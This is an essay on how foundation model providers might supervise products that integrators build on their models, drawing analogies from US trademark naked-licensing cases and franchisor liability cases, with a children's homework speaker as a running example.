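# How foundation model providers should supervise the products others build on their models

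## Who builds on foundation models, and what their providers can see

A foundation model is a large AI model that is trained on broad data and can serve as the base for many products. The company that trains it, the provider, often sells its own products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Providers also let other businesses, called integrators, build on their models to make products such as coding tools, legal software, companion apps and talking toys. The people who use these products are the end users, and many of them have no contract with the provider.

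Integrators do work that providers mostly could not do themselves. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a model's original developer is unlikely to have the capacity or sector knowledge to adapt it to every use. Providers publish usage policies, which are written rules on how their models may be used, and can cut off customers who break them. Providers' duties to the public for products they did not make are much less settled, including whether they should examine those products and who should pay when one causes harm.

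Two older areas of law deal with similar relationships. A trademark owner who licenses its name to a manufacturer has to monitor the quality of the goods to some extent. A franchisor, such as a hamburger chain whose restaurants belong to independent owners, is sometimes liable for what those owners do.

### One product, from model to child

Suppose a company of ten people makes a homework helper for children aged 8 to 12. It is a small desk speaker that works with an app on a parent's phone. On the box, the company describes it as a patient tutor that a child can use alone. The company can't afford to train its own model, so it rents one.

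When a child asks the speaker why nobody can divide by zero, the company's software turns the speech into text and puts together a request. The request starts with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the company wrote in advance, which tells the model to explain the method before giving the answer, use short words and keep to schoolwork. The conversation so far comes next, because in the simplest set-up the model keeps no memory between requests, and the child's new question comes last. The software sends the request over the internet to a server that runs the model. The reply goes back to the company, whose software can filter it before the speaker reads it aloud. This arrangement, in which the integrator calls a model that stays on somebody else's servers, is called API (application programming interface) access.

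The server may belong to the provider or to a reseller, meaning a cloud platform that passes access on to integrators. Developers can reach Claude directly or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that nearly half of its revenue in the first half of the year came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

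If the ten-person company buys through a reseller, the parent has a contract with the company, the company has one with the reseller, and the reseller has one with the provider. The child has no contract with anyone, so the provider has no direct agreement with the family, and perhaps only a limited one with the company.

The model gets its instructions from two of these parties. The provider shaped its general behaviour in training, including what it refuses to do, and the company added the system prompt. The company can keep all of the conversations, including recordings. The reseller or provider that runs the model has to process the text to answer it, but whether anyone there can read it afterwards depends on its data storage terms. When a reseller runs the model on its own servers, the text may never reach the provider.

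Some end users do have a contract with the provider. For example, 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's September developer conference, describes a "sign in with ChatGPT" feature that lets people spend their own ChatGPT allowance inside the products of 16 partners.

Other writers divide the chain differently. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains how the European Union's AI Act splits duties among the model provider, the system provider and the deployer. The ten-person company would be a system provider in that scheme, and a school that gave the speakers to its pupils would probably be a deployer. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop of companies, academics and civil society groups, adds "model adapters", who modify a model before somebody else builds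 on it. It also warns that with so many parties involved, there can be risks that nobody takes responsibility for. In the homework example, the provider could assume that the company has tested the speaker with children, while the company assumes that a famous model must already be safe for them.

### Three routes to a model

The company could get its model in three ways, and the choice largely determines what the provider can do later. It could get self-service API access by opening an account online and accepting the standard terms. It could negotiate a contract, as large customers do. Or it could download an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that training produced) anyone can copy and run without the provider's servers.

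| Route | What the provider can observe | What it can change | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service API access | Account and payment details, volume of use, and the text of requests where storage terms allow | The model, its filters and the standard terms | All use through the account, at once |
| Negotiated contract | The customer's identity and stated product, any reports the contract requires, and often less of the text | The model and its filters, within what the contract promises | Use through the account, subject to any notice period |
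| Downloaded weights | Public information and complaints | Future releases and their licences | Nothing by technical means; it can sue over a breach of licence |

The table assumes that the provider runs the model. If a reseller runs it instead, the reseller holds some of these powers, and the provider has to ask the reseller to use them.

Integrators on the self-service route can start and end their relationship with a provider quickly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who pay by usage. Much of the company's revenue carries no long-term commitment, and many contracts let the customer leave with little or no notice. An integrator that dislikes a provider's questions can switch to a rival, so a provider that asks more than its competitors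 do risks losing sales.

When a provider negotiates a contract, it learns who the customer is and what the customer plans to build, and it can add terms that require the customer to report incidents or allow inspections. Anthropic has been moving larger customers to multi-year deals with minimum spending in return for discounts, as Kahn describes, and a customer who wants the discount has a reason to accept such terms. But large customers also bargain, and among other things they ask the provider not to keep their data. A provider that agrees may see less of the conversations even though it knows more about the customer.

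The provider loses nearly all of this visibility when others download the model's weights. Partnership on AI notes that people can run many open models on fairly cheap hardware where nobody monitors them, while API access lets providers directly monitor use and respond to it. Serious commercial products also use open models. According to Sacra, the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Moonshot. An integrator without its own hardware can rent an open model from an independent host, which can then monitor use but may choose not to. For example, the American host Fireworks offers Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 with a promise to retain no data.

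### What the traffic leaves out

Providers can see the most when they run the model themselves and may read every request, but even then they see only text. If the product is a children's speaker, for example, the provider does not see the claim on the box that a child can use it alone, or the advertising, which might target six-year-olds. It also does not see whether the app has parental controls, or whether the speaker lights up at bedtime to invite another chat.

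The provider also cannot see who is speaking. The company's software has already turned the child's voice into text, and a question about fractions reads much the same from a child of nine, a parent checking the answer or an adult at evening classes. Sending the recording itself to a speech model would give the provider better evidence of the speaker's age. If the system prompt mentions children, a provider that reads it has strong evidence that children use the product. But nothing technical forces the company to mention them, and the companies that don't may well be the careless ones.

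Most of the missing facts are public, since anyone can buy the speaker and read the box. But the provider doesn't know which account in its records belongs to a product on a shelf, particularly if a reseller holds the account or one account serves several products.

An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human oversight. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the differences in what the model provider, system provider and deployer each know. If the homework helper could email a teacher, the model provider could see the model's request to send the message. It would know what happened next only if the company's software reported back.

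Providers have also agreed to limit what they can see. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it will not keep their prompts or the model's replies after processing a request, and that its staff cannot read them. Automated checks still run, though at first they examined only one interaction at a time. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system that looks for patterns across related interactions, while the content is held either on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys the customer controls. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity but not the conversation. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI retains for human review because the law requires it to report them.

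By contrast, Anthropic at first required business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It has since begun to soften this rule.

The homework company would have a good reason to ask for zero retention, since its data is children's conversations. If it qualified, the provider might learn that an account had triggered a serious alert but never learn that the account belonged to a children's product. The privacy and safety arguments are both strong, and they conflict most when the users are most vulnerable.

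Providers can still detect some violations. Anthropic estimated that customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which it could not have worked out without a fair amount of detection. Some outside experts quoted by Fried think much of this revenue came from distillation, which means querying a model an immense number of times to train another one. Distillation at that scale shows up in the volume and pattern of requests, but a misleading box in a homework helper does not.

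### How many integrators there are

No provider has published a separate count of integrators. OpenAI says 2.5 million businesses use its products. When it announced its first million, it counted every organisation that paid for either the workplace version of ChatGPT or its developer platform. If the newer figure was counted the same way, it includes both firms whose staff use a chatbot and firms that build something for others, and the integrators' share is unknown. Even if only one in twenty were integrators, there would be 125,000 of them.

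Anthropic's filing groups customers by how much they pay. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reports that more than 11,900 organisations and "prosumers" (individuals who use the product professionally) each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to 30 September 2026. Fried reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay $1 million or more a year, and 250 pay at least $10 million. Sacra counts about 40 million smaller customers, who supply 26% of revenue. Most of these are presumably individual subscribers, but they also include small integrators.

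A provider could get to know 11,900 customers, and it has a commercial reason to, but spending is a poor guide to which products need attention. The homework company, for example, would probably not be among those customers. Sacra lists a price for Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet 5.5 model of $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million tokens returned, a token being a word or a piece of one. If a homework session sends 30,000 tokens, most of them earlier conversation sent again, and returns 3,000, it costs 9 cents. If 5,000 children have ten sessions a month each, the yearly bill is $54,000, about half the threshold for Anthropic's list of larger customers.

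### Supervision and liability

Supervision means setting a standard for integrators, checking whether they meet it, and responding when they do not. For the homework helper, the standard might be that any product for young children must alert a parent when a child talks about self-harm. The provider could check by reading the system prompt, or by buying a speaker and trying it. It could respond by asking the integrator to fix the product, limiting what the integrator's account may do, or suspending the account.

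Making the model itself safer is different from supervising the products built on it. A provider that trains its model to handle talk of self-harm with care improves every product built on that model, without needing to know anything about those products. Partnership on AI sorts safeguards into "prevent, detect, respond". These groups closely resemble the three acts of supervision, but "prevent" also includes work on the model itself, namely filtering the training data and testing the model before release.

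Safer models reduce the need for supervision but do not remove it, because the same output can be appropriate in one product and wrong in another. A frank account of medieval punishments may suit an adult reader but not a nine-year-old listening to a smart speaker in their bedroom. Williams and colleagues describe two further problems, which arise when other developers modify a model. The original developer cannot foresee every modification, and the developers who modify the model may know too little about it to judge the risks they create.

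A provider deciding whether to supervise will also consider its own liability. Direct liability is liability for one's own careless act or defective product. If the provider received repeated warnings about the homework helper, did nothing, and a child came to harm, the family might bring a direct liability claim. Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong because of one's relationship to them, even when one is not at fault. The standard example is an employer who has to pay when a delivery driver causes a crash on the job. To decide whether a relationship is close enough, courts often look at how much control one party had over the other. Providers therefore have a reason to hesitate, because inspecting products and ordering changes may prevent harm but may also give a claimant evidence of control.

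Providers thus have many small customers they barely know, see only part of what those customers' products do, and have some reason to fear that looking more closely would harm their own interests. This leaves open which products a provider should supervise, how it should supervise them, and who should bear the risk.

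## Quality supervision in trademark licensing

A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that identifies for buyers the business responsible for a product. The owner can license it by letting another business put it on goods the owner did not make. In the United States, the owner must control the quality of those goods, and can lose the mark if it exercises no control. Lawyers call a licence without such control a naked licence. The rule requires a business to supervise products that another business makes and sells, much as a foundation model provider would if it supervised its integrators.

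### Why owners have to control their licensees

American courts once refused to let trademark owners license a name unless they handed over the business with it. Chestek (2018), in *The Corporate Enterprise as Trademark Owner*, describes a 1901 case about a medical preparation called Antiphlogistine. The owner kept the name for the liquid form and sold a Dr Campbell the right to use it on a solid form. The court reasoned that a name separated from its business becomes a false label, and that the owner had therefore abandoned the mark for the solid form. According to a leading 1936 treatise, this rule was especially important for medicines and other goods that might do harm. Courts gradually became more lenient, for example towards Coca-Cola, which supplied its syrup to bottlers and let them sell the finished drink under its name.

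Congress accepted licensing in the Lanham Act of 1946, the main federal trademark statute, on the condition that owners control the quality of what their licensees sell. Section 1055 of the US Code, *Use by related companies affecting validity and registration* (2021), treats a "related company's" use of a mark as benefiting the owner, so long as the mark does not deceive the public. Section 1127, as published on the government site govinfo, defines a related company as one whose use of the mark the owner controls "with respect to the nature and quality of the goods or services". If the owner does not exercise this control, the licensee is not a related company, and its sales do not help preserve the owner's rights.

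*Dawn Donut v. Hart's Food Stores*, a 1959 decision of the federal appeals court that covers New York, explains why the condition exists. Dawn Donut sold doughnut mix to bakers and let some of them sell the finished doughnuts under the Dawn name. It sued a Rochester-area grocery chain that sold its own "Dawn" baked goods, and the chain argued that Dawn should lose its trademark registrations because it did not control its bakers. All the judges agreed that a licensor has an "affirmative duty" to take reasonable measures to detect and prevent misleading uses of its mark by licensees. They reasoned that buyers can hardly discover a deceptive use before it happens and are slow to notice it afterwards, so only the licensor can protect them.

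The judges disagreed about whether Dawn had supervised its licensees enough. The main evidence that it had was that two salesmen regularly visited their customers. The majority let the trial judge's finding of adequate control stand, partly because the grocery chain had the burden of proof. Judge Lumbard, who wrote the opinion but dissented on this point, noted that one salesman could inspect only when he could "get into the shop", and perhaps did not know enough about the mix to judge what he saw. Some of the bakers had signed contracts to use only Dawn's mix and follow its directions, but the contracts did not provide for inspections. One baker had used Dawn packaging to sell doughnuts made from another company's mix.

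Dawn was in much like the position of a foundation model provider. It made an ingredient, other businesses finished the product where Dawn could not see the work, and the public saw Dawn's name. The company that makes the homework helper builds its product from a rented model, roughly as the bakers made theirs from the mix.

Other owners did less than Dawn and lost their marks. Barcamerica licensed the name "Leonardo Da Vinci" to a winery. When it sued Tyfield, an importer of Italian wine with the same name, Tyfield argued that Barcamerica had abandoned the mark. According to the case-summary site LSD.Law, Barcamerica's principal, George Barca, claimed to have controlled quality through occasional informal tastings and by relying on the reputation of the winery's original winemaker, who had since died. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that Barcamerica had no contractual right to inspect, did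 no organised testing and had not shown that it knew about the winery's own controls. In 2002 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Barcamerica had abandoned the mark. According to FindLaw's summary of the ruling, *Barcamerica Int'l USA Trust v. Tyfield Importers, Inc* (2002), the owner had played no role in holding the wine to any standard.

In a Chicago case, the owners of the name "Eva's Bridal" had licensed it to a relative's wedding-dress shop for $75,000 a year. The licence expired, the relative kept using the name without paying, and the owners sued. They admitted that they had never tried to control the shop, but said they had no need to because they never doubted its high standards. Easterbrook (2011), in *Eva's Bridal Ltd. v. Halanick Enterprises, Inc.*, rejected this argument. The law requires consistent quality, which need not be high.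 Kentucky Fried Chicken has a valid mark even though none of its branches has a Michelin star. Shoppers rely on a mark to know "what to expect – and whom to blame", and a licensor that leaves everything to the licensee makes it useless for either purpose. Easterbrook thought that the licensor's self-interest largely determines how much control is enough, along with the nature of the business and what customers expect.

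Many other countries require much less. In the United Kingdom, the Trade Marks Act 1994 does not require quality control for a licence to be valid, and in *Scandecor* (2001) the House of Lords leaned toward the view that a licence without control is not inherently deceptive, since customers rely on the owner's interest in protecting its name. European Union law lets an owner enforce quality terms against a licensee but does not require a licence to contain any. The owner risks losing the mark only if its use has become liable to mislead the public. Canada is closer to the American position. Trademark law therefore gives a provider that sells worldwide a real reason to supervise products that carry its name, but only in some markets.

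### The Freecycle case

The most useful case for foundation models involves the Freecycle Network, a non-profit that Deron Beal founded in Arizona in 2003 for people giving away things like old furniture. Local volunteers ran its groups, mostly on Yahoo! Groups, an online discussion service. Beal at first policed the use of the Freecycle name and logo himself, but as the Network grew, it came to rely on the groups' volunteer moderators.

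In October 2003 Lisanne Abraham started a group in Sunnyvale, California, without the Network's knowledge, then asked Beal for a logo. Beal replied that Abraham could take one from the website, "just don't use it for commercial purposes", or could get help making a fancier one. That email was the only written exchange between them about the marks until November 2005, when the Network ordered the group to stop using the name. Yahoo! then closed the group at the Network's request. The group sued, arguing that the Network had licensed its name without controlling quality and so had no rights left to enforce.

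The Ninth Circuit agreed. In *FreecycleSunnyvale v. The Freecycle Network*, Callahan (2010) wrote that anyone alleging a naked licence must meet a demanding standard of proof because the owner could lose its trademark. The Sunnyvale group met that standard without a trial. The court considered whether the Network had kept a contractual right to control quality, had actually controlled quality, or had reasonably relied on the group to maintain it.

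The Network conceded that it had no express licence agreement but argued that Beal's email amounted to an implied one. The court replied that even if it did, the email gave the Network no right to inspect or supervise the group, and no power to end the licence if the group used the logo commercially.

A trademark owner can show adequate quality control without a contract if it supervises the licensee anyway, so the Network cited what it regarded as its quality standards, including the Yahoo! Groups terms of service. The court rejected the terms of service partly because the Network had never required the Sunnyvale group to use Yahoo! or accept them. More importantly, they covered generic online conduct, such as spam and harassment, and applied to every Yahoo! group, so they could not control the quality of freecycling in particular.

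The etiquette guidelines on the Network's website were about freecycling, but they were voluntary and vague. Groups could adopt, change or ignore them, and the Sunnyvale group had rewritten them. In January 2004, a majority of moderators voted to require every group to follow the Network's rule that items must be "Free, Legal & Appropriate for All Ages", but the court found that groups did not have to adopt it and that each interpreted it differently. The ban on commercial use did not concern quality. The Network also relied on its "Freecycle Ethos", which left enforcement to local groups and expected them to vary. The court thought that a standard designed to vary could not ensure consistency. It added that even if these measures had been about quality, they would have failed because nobody enforced them.

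The Network's remaining argument was that it had reasonably relied on the group. Courts accept such reliance only where licensor and licensee work closely together. Callahan cited examples from earlier cases, including a licensor who made 90% of the components in the licensee's product and had known the licensee for ten years, and two siblings who had been in business together for 17 years. Even in a close relationship, trust is not enough without some other sign of control, such as periodic inspection, and the Network could point only to an email and a phone call.

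The Network also argued that it should face a lower standard because giving away furniture is not dangerous and people expect local groups to differ. The court accepted that the amount of inspection required depends on what customers reasonably expect. It did not have to decide how low the standard could go, because nothing the Network had done would meet even a low one.

### Would a usage policy count?

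A provider's usage policy would fare better than the Yahoo! terms in one respect, because integrators have to accept it to get access and the provider can suspend those who break it. The Sunnyvale group had made no promise about quality, and the Network could only ask Yahoo! to intervene.

The content of the policy is more of a problem, because many of the rules in a typical policy apply to every customer, whatever they build. A ban on writing malware or running scams is worth having, but it doesn't set a quality standard for a homework tutor, just as a ban on spam doesn't set one for freecycling. An integrator could obey every such rule and still sell a speaker that teaches fractions wrongly and carries on with the lesson when a child says something alarming. Providers also publish advice for developers, but an integrator can follow, adapt or skip it, which makes it etiquette in the *Freecycle*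 court's terms.

Rules for particular kinds of product would be different. For example, requiring a parental alert for talk of self-harm would set a standard for what a children's product does for its users. A court could reasonably call that quality control if the provider also checked for compliance. Automated scanning of requests is a kind of actual control, and more than the Network ever did. But a scan for malware or fraud tests how the integrator behaves and cannot detect that the parental alert is missing from the app.

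A provider could rely on only some integrators to control quality themselves. A large customer with a multi-year contract and regular meetings with the provider's engineers might have the close working relationship that courts look for. A ten-person company that opened an account online has about as little relationship with the provider as Abraham had with Beal in FreecycleSunnyvale v. Freecycle Network, where the court found no close working relationship.

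A general usage policy alone would therefore probably not count as quality control. Adding a few product-specific rules, a right to inspect and an occasional inspection might be enough, since American courts tend to accept modest efforts. *Loss of Trademark Rights from Naked Licensing* (Paul, Kacedon and Tull, 2011) advises licensors after *Freecycle* to include at least a duty to maintain quality, a right to monitor it and a right to cancel the licence if quality falls. It also advises them to carry out inspections whenever possible. These conclusions about model providers are predictions from cases about doughnuts, wine and dresses, and they matter in trademark law only when the provider has licensed its name.

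### Badges, true statements and products with no name

Some providers license their names and even require their use. Meta requires products built on its Llama models to display "Built with Llama". The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* licenses the name only for meeting the agreement's naming requirement, requires licensees to follow Meta's brand guidelines, and assigns all the resulting goodwill to Meta. Brand guidelines usually govern how a name looks on a page, and the trademark clause sets no standard for how the product should work and gives Meta no right to inspect it.

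If a court read "Built with Llama" as a promise about the whole product, it could find that Meta had granted a naked licence. Meta's best defence would be that the badge names only an ingredient, whose quality Meta controlled when it made the model. Lumbard's dissent in *Dawn Donut* offers some support for separating the ingredient from the finished product. Lumbard would have limited any cancellation to the finished baked goods and let Dawn keep its name on the bags of mix, unless there was evidence of misuse there too. A shared ingredient is a poor guide to the quality of the finished product. Easterbrook wrote that Safeway could not license its name to an uncontrolled corner shop merely because every grocery sells Coca-Cola and Wheaties.

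This defence is weaker for open-weight models, because an integrator can retrain the model. Cursor did so with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and launched the result, Composer 2, in March 2026 without naming the base model. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that within hours a developer intercepted the software's requests and found Kimi's name in the model identifier. A Cursor co-founder conceded that the company should have disclosed it, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the further training. Cursor says that only about a quarter of the computing power used to train Composer 2 went into the Kimi base. A "Kimi" badge would have correctly identified the base model, but Moonshot could hardly have vouched for the effects of Cursor's training.

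Tech Newsday's *Cursor's Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* reports that the licence for Kimi K2.5 requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display attribution prominently in their products. It adds that Cursor's reported revenue was above that threshold and its interface did not mention Kimi. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, at first raised concerns about a breach, then said that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks. It is not public whether that arrangement replaced the display requirement.

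The clause dates from the licence for the earlier Kimi K2. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the K2 version, which applies to products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The wording shows that Moonshot wanted credit from successful companies. Maffulli (2025) raised the clause on an Open Source Initiative mailing list in *A new kind of badgeware license?*. "Badgeware" is software whose licence requires users to display the maker's name. A small maker of children's toys would never reach the threshold, so it would not have to display the badge, even though a parent might want to know about the model. The licence for the newer Kimi K3 also requires large companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement, where Moonshot could include quality terms.

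A badge can also be easy to miss. MiniMax, another AI company, requires the words "Built with MiniMax AI" but accepts them on an about page or in the product documentation.

An integrator may also name a model without a licence, as when the homework company truthfully prints "runs on Claude" on its box. Mitchell's *Trademark Undefined Behavior*, a lawyer's essay on open-source software, explains that trademark law is meant to let people use a trademark to refer to the actual product, and that doing so often needs no permission. Beebe's *Defenses and Limitations* (2015) sets out a statutory defence for people who use a term fairly and in good faith to describe their own goods. Courts have developed a separate defence, called nominative fair use, for naming somebody else's product. In a 1992 case about newspaper polls on a pop group, the Ninth Circuit required that the product be hard to identify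 without the name, that the user use no more of the mark than necessary, and that nothing suggest the owner's endorsement.

A provider in this position is not a licensor, so the duty in *Dawn Donut* does not apply to it. Some sellers of AI toys have advertised them as running on a named model. A parent cannot tell from the box whether the provider gave permission, and may trust the product just as much either way. The provider can object if the wording implies approval, as "Claude-approved for ages 8 to 12" would, but trademark law does not require it to inspect the product first.

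The homework company could also say nothing about the model, as Cursor did at launch. Its customers would then rely on the company's own name, and trademark law would give the provider no reason to supervise. This may be the usual case. *Beyond the source code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) reports an audit of 28,516 applications by Jewitt and colleagues, which found that only 5.75% preserved a compliant licence notice for the model they used. Few end users would ever open these notices, so the figure measures something narrower than branding, but it suggests that information about the model often doesn't reach the public, even where a licence requires integrators to pass it on.

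### From a name to a duty

The trademark cases suggest a broader argument for supervision. People rely on a provider's name when they choose a product. The provider profits from that reliance and can check the product more easily than they can. It should therefore check the product, and withhold its name from integrators that fall short.

The premise about reliance is plausible for a famous name on a children's product, since a parent has few other ways to judge how a smart speaker will talk to a child. It is less plausible for a line in a business tool's documentation. The cases offer little help in measuring reliance, because courts can find a naked licence without evidence that any shopper was misled. To find out, a provider could ask buyers what they think "built with" means.

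It is easier to show that providers profit. The owners of Eva's Bridal collected a fee for the name itself, whereas a provider charges for use of the model, so it earns the same whether or not the product mentions the model. Dawn likewise made its money from mix, and supplied bakers with packaging free or cheaply to sell more of it. A company that gives away its weights may earn nothing directly from a particular product, although a required badge at least brings it publicity.

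Dawn's position differs most from a foundation model provider's in how hard it is to check quality. Dawn had 16 active licensees at the time of the trial, while a large provider has vastly more integrators and sees much less of each. But under trademark law, having many licensees has never excused an owner from supervising them, and the Network lost its mark despite its growth. An owner that cannot supervise everyone can license its name to fewer businesses. A provider could likewise sell model access widely but reserve its badge for products it has examined, so that it would have to examine only those whose developers wanted the badge.

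A duty that depends on the model's name would not cover products that don't carry it. An integrator that expects to fail an inspection could remove the name and keep using the model. Providers would also have an incentive to forbid integrators from naming them, which would leave the public knowing less than before. The best reply is the reasoning in *Dawn Donut*, where the court put the duty on the licensor because the licensor could protect buyers and they could not protect themselves. Buyers of a speaker sold without the model's name are in an even worse position, since they do not know whose model it uses. I think this is a good reason for some duty, but it depends on what the provider knows and can do rather than on the name. It is much stronger when the provider runs the model than when somebody has downloaded the weights.

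Another difficulty is that the doctrine protects consistency, and a product can be consistently unsafe. Uniformity would also be the wrong goal for products built on a foundation model, because a legal research tool and a toy should behave differently. A defender of the analogy can reply that courts tie the required control to customers' reasonable expectations. Parents expect a toy to be safe, so a licensor that ignored safety would be failing to control the quality they care about. The 1936 treatise's special concern for medicines and the Freecycle Network's attempt to get a lower standard for a harmless activity both suggest that supervision should be stricter where a product can do more damage. This reply is fairly convincing, but it supports a minimum standard for each type of product, which is more than trademark courts have ever had to specify.

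The sanction is the weakest part of the analogy. An owner that supervises badly loses its mark, but a person injured by the product gets nothing from the doctrine. The people who benefited in the cases were a wine importer, a relative who had stopped paying for a shop name, and a local group that wanted to keep its logo. The public may even be worse off, since the former owner can no longer stop others from using the name. Other areas of law can provide compensation, however, and the threat of losing a mark could still help prevent injuries. Losing its name would seriously harm a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so the threat could lead it to supervise products before anyone is hurt. But the threat doesn't affect a provider that never licenses its name.

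Trademark owners also cannot stop supervising their licensees to avoid the risk of liability that comes with control, because they would then lose the mark. Franchisors have had to deal with this dilemma more than anyone.

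## Franchisor control and the liability it brings

A franchisor lets independent owners run restaurants, hotels or shops under its name and by its methods, in return for fees. When someone is hurt at one of these businesses, their lawyers can argue that the franchisor runs the business and should pay, citing the manuals and inspections it uses to protect its trademark. American courts do not all agree on which kinds of control should make a franchisor liable.

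### Harassment at a pizza franchise

In November 2008 Taylor Patterson took a job at a Southern California Domino's owned by a franchisee, Daniel Poff. She alleged that an assistant manager, Renee Miranda, groped and harassed her whenever they shared a shift. She told Poff, and her father called the police and a Domino's complaint line meant for customers. Poff suspended Miranda and began investigating, and Miranda stopped coming to work. Patterson resigned and sued Miranda, Poff's company and Domino's. By the following summer Domino's had ended the franchise, and Poff apparently then filed for bankruptcy, which left Domino's as the defendant best able to pay.

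Domino's set and enforced detailed standards for cooking, delivery, uniforms, hygiene and computer systems. Its area leader, Claudia Lee, monitored 101 franchises and testified that she visited Poff's every two weeks. When she heard about the harassment complaint, she told Poff, "You've got to get rid of this guy." But the contract made Poff solely responsible for hiring, supervising and paying the staff, and Poff had written the store's harassment policy.

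In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), the California Supreme Court sided with Domino's by four votes to three. Justice Baxter wrote that a detailed operating system does not by itself make a franchisor liable for how a franchisee's staff treat each other. The franchisor is liable only if it has kept or assumed "a general right of control" over matters such as hiring, supervision, discipline, dismissal and the relevant day-to-day behaviour of the staff. The majority treated Lee's remark as advice because Lee did not threaten a penalty and Poff went ahead with his own investigation.

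Justice Werdegar, writing for the three dissenters, mostly accepted this statement of the law but thought a jury should decide the facts. Poff had testified that a franchisee who ignored Lee's suggestions was "out of business very quickly". Lee had also told Poff that another manager, who had used Domino's bags to deliver other food, was hurting the franchise, and Poff fired that manager a few weeks later. Werdegar reasoned that Lee had little need to repeat the warning after that, and that if Domino's could force Poff to dismiss people, they were its employees too, regardless of the contract's terms.

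A provider's safety team could easily end up in Lee's position. If it "recommends" a change to a company whose only product runs on the provider's model, the company may feel it has no choice. The case is a loose guide to liability for products, though, because the majority limited its ruling to claims that depend on an employment or agency relationship, and the harm was one worker's treatment of another.

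### Control over what did the harm

Another line of cases ties a franchisor's liability to its control over the part of the business that caused the harm. In 1999 Harvey Pierce, a jail inmate on work release, walked out of his job at a franchised Arby's in Madison, Wisconsin, without permission. He crossed the street and shot a former girlfriend, Robin Kerl, and her fiancé, David Jones. Jones died and Kerl was permanently disabled. Kerl and Jones's estate argued that the franchisee had supervised Pierce negligently and that Arby's was vicariously liable.

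In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Kerl v. Dennis Rasmussen, Inc* (2004), Justice Sykes held that a franchisor is vicariously liable only if it controls, or has the right to control, the daily operation of "the specific aspect of the franchisee's business" that allegedly caused the harm. The franchisor, Arby's, specified the building and equipment, approved suppliers, could inspect the premises and test the food, and could end the licence if the franchisee did not correct a failure within ten days. These powers did not make Arby's liable, because the aspect at issue was the supervision of employees, which it had left to the franchisee.

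Sykes gave two main reasons. The first was that franchisors write standards into contracts largely because they are not present to manage each outlet, so the standards are poor evidence of daily control. The second was that liability without fault is easiest to justify when it falls on somebody who could have made the business safer. Courts in Massachusetts and Idaho have since adopted similar tests. Maine's highest court chose to keep the traditional agency test in 2010, but Domino's, the franchisor in that case, still won.

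Unlike the harassment and shooting cases, *Miller v. McDonald's*, which the Oregon Court of Appeals decided in 1997, involved a defective product. A customer bit into a sapphire in a Big Mac at a franchised restaurant, and the court let the claim against McDonald's go to trial. Because McDonald's had imposed "precise methods" of handling and preparing food, a jury could find that it controlled the part of the business that had failed. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought *Miller* gave unusual weight to ordinary brand standards, but accepted that the Oregon court was right to examine control over that part of the business.

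*Miller* also involved apparent agency, a separate ground of liability. Under apparent agency, a franchisor may be liable if it presented the restaurant as its own and the customer justifiably relied on that, even if the franchisor took no part in the cooking. According to LSD.Law's *Miller v. McDonald's Corp*, the court left both grounds to the jury.

A Georgia court ruled the other way in 2000 on a similar complaint. A customer had caught hepatitis A from food at a Schlotzsky's restaurant, and the court held that mandatory food preparation standards did not give the franchisor control of daily operations. The position on food is uncertain even within Wisconsin. Wisconsin Law Journal's *Franchisors Case Analysis* (2003), a commentary on the lower court's ruling in the Arby's case, found "markedly mixed signals" about a hypothetical food poisoning. The judges seemed to think that a franchisor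 would be liable for defects in product quality, yet Arby's could only have ended the contract if the franchisee failed to fix them. An AI tutor's dangerous answer is closer to bad food than to a badly supervised employee, so this is the uncertainty that matters most to a provider.

Oregon's courts have since made both grounds harder to prove. In *Viado v. Domino's Pizza, LLC* (2009), which Domino's won, the Oregon Court of Appeals repeated that an agent must be under another's control and also act on that other's behalf. In 2012, the state's supreme court addressed liability based on appearances in a patient's suit against the Willamette Spinal Center over an operation by a surgeon who rented space there. According to Willamette University's summary (2012), the patient had to have reasonably believed that the center itself provided medical care rather than merely housing independent doctors.

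### Recent decisions in both directions

California still has a precedent that should worry a provider. In 2013 an appeal court held Liberty Tax Service vicariously liable for its franchisees' misleading advertisements for loans against tax refunds. Wolf and Schepler's *Caught Between Scylla and Charybdis* reports that Liberty's manual covered advertising step by step, along with discounts, opening hours and when to clean the bathrooms. The court thought this was more control than Liberty needed to protect its name. Although that control had helped make Liberty liable, the court upheld an order requiring more supervision. Liberty had to monitor its franchisees' advertising, punish violations and report them to the state's attorney general. The order also included about $1.17 million in civil penalties. The California Supreme Court cited the case a year later without disapproving of it.

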